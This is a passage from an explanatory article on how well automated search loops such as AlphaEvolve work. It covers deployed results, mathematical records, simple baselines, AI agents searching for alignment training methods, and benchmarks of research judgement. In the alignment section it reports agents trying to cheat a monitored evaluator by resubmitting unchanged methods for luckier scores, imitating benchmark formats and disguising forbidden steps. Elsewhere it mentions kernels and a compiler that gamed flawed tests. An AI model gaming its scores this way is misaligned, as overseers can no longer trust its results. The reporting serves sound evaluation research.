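In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published a longer list of results. AlphaEvolve had achieved a 20% cut in "write amplification", the amount of data written to storage for each unit saved, in Google's distributed database, Spanner. It also contributed ideas for compiler optimisations that made software nearly 9% smaller, and took two days instead of months to find better rules for managing caches.

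Several of the results come from outside Google's infrastructure. A system used with PacBio's sequencing machines made 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger sped up its molecular simulations about fourfold.

These results are harder to assess than the scheduling rule because the report doesn't describe the evaluators or the tests. It quotes a PacBio director and a technical lead at Schrödinger, who say the improvements are useful to them. Their statements are better evidence than a benchmark score alone, though both companies are partners in Google's announcement.

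Some of the gains are also smaller than they sound. FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4% and saves over 15,000 kilometres a year. If the percentage refers to distance, those routes total only about 144,000 kilometres a year.

In another case, AlphaEvolve raised the rate at which a neural network finds feasible solutions to a power-grid problem from 14% to over 88%. A feasible solution respects the limits of the grid, but the operator also wants cheap electricity, and the report gives no cost figure.

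### Mathematical records

In mathematics, anyone can check a published construction, so outsiders don't have to trust Google's measurements. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. Some of the matched results may already be the best possible, in which case there was nothing better to find.

Some of AlphaEvolve's new records are small advances. In the original white paper, it lowered the bound on Erdős's overlap problem from 0.380926 to 0.380924. It also found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Davis (2025) points out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that the proven upper limit is 868 spheres, so the new arrangement closes only 0.36% of the gap between the previous record and that limit. Davis, a computer scientist who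 stresses that he is not a mathematician, finds two earlier papers on the sphere problem more interesting because their methods seem more likely to lead to further results.

AlphaEvolve's most publicised result shows that an exact score can differ from what people want. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method needs 49. But many applications use real numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. Davis calculates that AlphaEvolve's method therefore needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications, more than the standard method's 49.

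In theory, the method saves work on large complex-valued matrices. Applied at five levels to 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, it needs (48/49)⁵ ≈ 90% as many multiplications as Strassen's algorithm. This count ignores additions and the time spent moving data, which also affect speed.

Davis also complained that Google had published only the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records, and that it had not reported how much human work, computing or trial and error the results took. The later study by Georgiev and colleagues answered much of the first complaint by describing failures as well as successes. The second still applies to most of the deployed results. Davis called those results impressive but said there was too little information to judge them.

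Some of Davis's other doubts have held up less well. He saw no sign that AlphaEvolve had written code in any language except Python, but the white paper says it edited the TPU circuit in Verilog, a language for designing hardware. He also saw "zero evidence" that it would be useful in science outside mathematics, but the PacBio result is some evidence that it is.

### How much the search itself contributes

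A deployed improvement shows that the final program is good, but not that an elaborate search was needed to find it. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two much simpler methods. The first sends an LLM the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. The second works in rounds, and each new prompt includes a random selection of the programs that ran successfully in the previous round.

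Neither method uses scores to choose parents. The evaluator only filters out programs that fail and picks the best one at the end, so the score has almost no influence on the LLM's input.

Gideoni and colleagues gave both methods and ShinkaEvolve $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The method with rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six, and plain repeated sampling did so on four. These are five of the nine:

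| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's overlap problem | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
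| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so its figures come from the original paper and probably reflect a much larger budget. Its large lead on the last two problems could come from the budget, the search method or expert advice in the prompts. The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is fairer, but it rests on a single ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, so there is no obvious motive to make it look bad.

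The problem setup often mattered more than the search. On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and the three other methods lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the evaluator so that candidates could use a larger class of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

Hints in the prompt also affected results. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert advice on packing circles, but in one of three with a minimal prompt.

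In another test, Gideoni and colleagues used the methods to design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with a small LLM. All of the methods led to procedures that had scored well by chance in a noisy evaluation. None, including the more elaborate searches, beat asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The researchers then retested the most promising procedures more thoroughly before choosing one. With this change, repeated sampling found a procedure about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

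Other evidence favours the full loop. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and the touching-spheres problem when every prompt contained only the starting program. In the kernel competition described in the previous section, building on earlier programs cut the running time by more than half without updating the model's weights.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the method with rounds also builds on earlier programs. Its success suggests that complicated rules for choosing which programs to reuse may add little, at least with budgets of around $20, but it doesn't show that reuse is pointless. Choosing good programs to build on is more likely to matter for problems that need many successive small improvements, such as tuning a kernel.

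Google's 0.7% gain is still real, but the scheduling function has only four terms, so repeated sampling might also have found it. The white paper doesn't report testing this.

### Alignment research with a score

AI safety research is a useful comparison because only some of it comes with a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied scored problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude model that the agents used.

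Five agents worked on each problem in parallel and shared their results. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The evaluator then ran three to five safety benchmarks and calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each. The final score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 40%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 20%, compared with an ordinary average of 28%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

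Each problem also had a hidden benchmark that the agents never saw. On all ten of these, the method with the highest score beat the untrained model. Chen and colleagues then ran Petri, an automated audit in which an LLM holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Petri is the better test because they had not used it to select the methods. The chosen methods improved behaviour in almost every case. The gains on the hidden benchmarks also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Results from optimising against a single benchmark did not generalise.

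Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not see how it performed and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it probably includes some luck.

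In a fairer test, 30 new groups of agents started from a human idea and 30 others chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. This suggests that the agents did not need an expert's initial idea, though experts had still chosen the problems and benchmarks.

The agents also tried to cheat, but rarely. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, like the contestants who redrew their test inputs in ECDSA.Fail. In the other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

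In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This evidence is weaker than the main study's because Petri also guided the search here.

### Research judgement without a score

For much safety research, nobody can write an evaluator. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can at least choose between research proposals. An LLM wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them. The test consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher confidently preferred one proposal by at least two points out of five.

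Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and every other model was close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so Fable 5's result is only weak evidence of skill.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance here.

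Each proposal responded to a question, and the results were poor partly because the models tended to prefer the proposal that answered its question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question for the 18 pairs in which both proposals responded to the same one, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 did much better, at 69%, on pairs whose proposals responded to different questions.

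The human ratings were also unreliable. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed on only 53% of comparisons between responses to the same question, so an optimiser trained on those initial ratings would have been learning from something close to noise. Agreement rose after Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their views and kept only confident judgements with a large difference in score.

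A commenter on the forum LessWrong objects that neither the researchers nor the models in *TASTE* had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote short answers without searching the web. More effort might change both figures. Even perfect agreement with the researchers would not show that the preferred projects would succeed, since nobody carried them out.

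In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank 415 small experiments based on recent papers on language processing, and a separate system then tried to run them all. The models' top-ranked experiments were better than random picks, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the ones the models had written down first.

In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), by contrast, models and human experts received scores as they planned one experiment after another on eight machine-learning problems. The best expert needed about 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result, although the uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two tests measure different skills, but the difference in results suggests that current models are much better at using feedback than at judging ideas without it.

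Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why this matters for safety. If neither people nor AI agents can spot certain errors in automated research, its results may be convincing but wrong. A compiler rejects a failed proof, but no equivalent check catches a flawed argument that a future model is safe.

### Comparing the successes with the failures

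Four features help to explain these results and the failures in earlier sections:

| Case | Closeness of the score to the goal | Exact check | Noise | Confirmation before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's job scheduling | Close, based on real workloads | Borg allows only valid choices | Not reported | New workloads |
| Tile sizes for Gemini | Fairly close, on real chips and shapes | The calculation can't change | Some, from timing | New matrix shapes |
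| Mathematical constructions | The same, if the evaluator is sound | Usually quick | Usually none | Anyone can check |
| Alignment training methods | Moderate, through several benchmarks | None | Considerable | Hidden benchmark and audits |
| Sakana's first GPU kernels | Close in principle | None, and the test had a loophole | Some, from timing | Not enough; users found the flaw |
| KernelBench kernels for training | Distant, forward pass only | None; a test needs a training run | Some, from timing | Most failed it |
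| The compiler with saved answers | Moderate, one feature at a time | None | Little | Failed every hidden test |
| Choice of research proposals | No score for success | None | Experts often disagree | Nobody ran the projects |

The amount of noise in a score doesn't reliably show whether a loop improved the real objective. The alignment agents succeeded despite a noisy score because other tests confirmed their best methods. The compiler with saved answers was useless even though its score had almost no noise.

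How closely the score matches the real objective is a better guide, but it isn't enough either. Sakana's evaluator measured roughly what users wanted, the speed of correct kernels, but a flaw in its code still produced false results. Google's two best cases avoided that problem by letting the search choose only among valid options. This is often easier than checking arbitrary code, and a user can sometimes arrange it by moving the markers around the editable block, but the search then can't discover a fundamentally different algorithm.

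Independent confirmation stops bad programs from reaching users but, unlike the other three features, doesn't help the search produce better ones. The KernelBench kernels failed at this stage, so they wasted some of the researchers' computing time but did no further harm. AIDE²'s held-out gains also come from a loop that tested its agents on private data before accepting them.

The published results also look better than the typical run because they are the ones that passed confirmation. Google reports the AlphaEvolve programs that passed its tests and went into use, but not how many projects it abandoned. If nine in ten projects failed the final check, the 0.7% saving would still be real, but a new user would be much less likely to have a similar success than the published list suggests.
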